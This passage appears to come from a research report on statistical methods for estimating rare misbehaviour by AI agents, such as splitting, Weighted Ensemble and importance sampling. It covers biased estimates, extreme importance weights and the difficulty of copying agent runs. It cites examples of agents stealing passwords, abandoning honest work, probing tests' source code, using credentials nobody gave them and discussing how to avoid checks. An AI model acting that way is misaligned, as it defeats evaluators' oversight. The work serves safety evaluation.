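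Multilevel splitting discards every prefix below a level, while Weighted Ensemble always keeps some low-scoring ones. Discarding them doesn't bias the estimate if every case of the event being estimated must pass each level. But if an evaluator applied the levels to an agent's prefixes, the method would discard every run that looks harmless at a checkpoint and misbehaves later. This would bias the estimate in the same way as stopping low-scoring runs with certainty.

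The random changes in step 4 are also hard to apply to an agent, because slightly changing an early action may invalidate everything that followed. Parulekar and Liu avoid the problem by changing a model's internal activations instead of its input text. Their estimate is unbiased only if the distribution they fit describes those activations correctly.

### Importance sampling and extreme weights

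Importance sampling draws runs from an altered model that misbehaves more often than the original. If the original model produces a run $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the altered model produces it with probability $q(y)$, the evaluator weights that run by $p(y)/q(y)$. The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every misbehaving run that the original can.

The danger is that the altered model may almost never misbehave in some of the ways the original does. Suppose the original model can steal a password by two routes and takes each in 1 in a million runs. The altered model takes the first route in half of its runs. On the second route, it is half as likely as the original to make the necessary choice at each of 20 decisions, so it takes that route in about 1 in a trillion runs.

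In 1,000 runs, about 500 take the first route, each with a weight of 2 in a million. The estimate is 1 in a million, half the true value, and it looks very precise because all the weights are equal. If a run ever took the second route, its weight would be $2^{20}$, about a million, and that run alone would raise the estimated probability to more than 1,000. The estimate is right on average only because such impossibly high results balance the many that are too low.

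Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. Let $f$ be the share of the altered model's runs that show the behaviour, and $D$ a measure of how unevenly the altered model favours the different routes. With $N$ runs and a true probability of $p$, the variance is

$$\frac{p^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-f}{f}+\frac{D}{f}\right].$$

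Training the altered model to misbehave more often raises $f$, but it can raise $D$ too if the model concentrates on the route that is easiest to find. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the altered model for moving too far from the original, and strengthen the penalty when the observed weights become too unequal. They point out that the observed weights give no information about a route that never appeared.

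The gains were much larger than with Weighted Ensemble. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training is counted. The events were simple, such as a given word fragment appearing in a text of at most 50 tokens, so their true probabilities could be calculated. Even so, estimates from 128 samples were sometimes off by a factor of 16.

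Long agent runs would make the weights far more extreme, since the ratios for all generated tokens multiply. If a run has 50,000 generated tokens and the ratio is 1.001 at each, the weight is about $5\times10^{21}$. So an evaluator would probably have to alter the model at only a few decisions. Like AgentStop, the method needs token probabilities, but here from both models.

### What agents add

The experiments behind these methods are far from an agent working on a long task:

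| Study | What the method changes | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Number of copies of each prefix | Generated text: short stories and chatbot answers |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's weights | Generated text of up to 50 tokens |
| Parulekar and Liu | Internal activations | Language models with one to four layers |
| *SCARCE* | Samples near a failure | Handwritten digits and a safety classifier's activations |

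The first practical difficulty is copying a run partway through. A text prefix is very easy to copy, but an agent's prefix also includes edited files, running programs, databases and open connections. Shen and colleagues resumed coding runs from many different steps, so copying is feasible in some environments, but each copy has to behave as the original would have. If copying a virtual machine shuts down a server that the agent had started, the copies may fail where the original would have succeeded, and the proof that the estimate is unbiased no longer applies. Random continuation needs no copies, so it is much easier to use with agents.

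Actions on live systems are a more serious problem, because copying an agent's files doesn't undo an email or a payment. Weighted Ensemble makes more copies of the prefixes closest to causing harm, so using it on live systems would multiply the harm. The copies could also interfere with one another. If two try to register the same username, the second will fail for a reason unrelated to the agent. The evaluator therefore needs a separate simulated service for each copy, and the result then describes the agent's behaviour in the simulation.

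Agent runs also end at different times, but a finished run can keep its weight and result while the others continue. Weighted Ensemble keeps the total number of runs constant, so it saves compute only by making each run more informative. Copies of long prefixes also take a lot of compute, because late steps use the most.

Finally, the evaluator has to rank prefixes by danger, not by the chance of failing the task. A failure monitor could reasonably have stopped the SWE-Marathon agent that gave up on honest work after about 25 steps, but a search for misconduct should copy that run. Useful signs of danger might include looking for the tests' source code, trying credentials that nobody gave the agent, or discussing how to avoid a check. Being stuck could be another sign, but used alone it would miss an agent that does harm while making good progress. A poor ranking wouldn't bias the estimate,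 but it could easily waste the whole search, as the random bins did in the story test.
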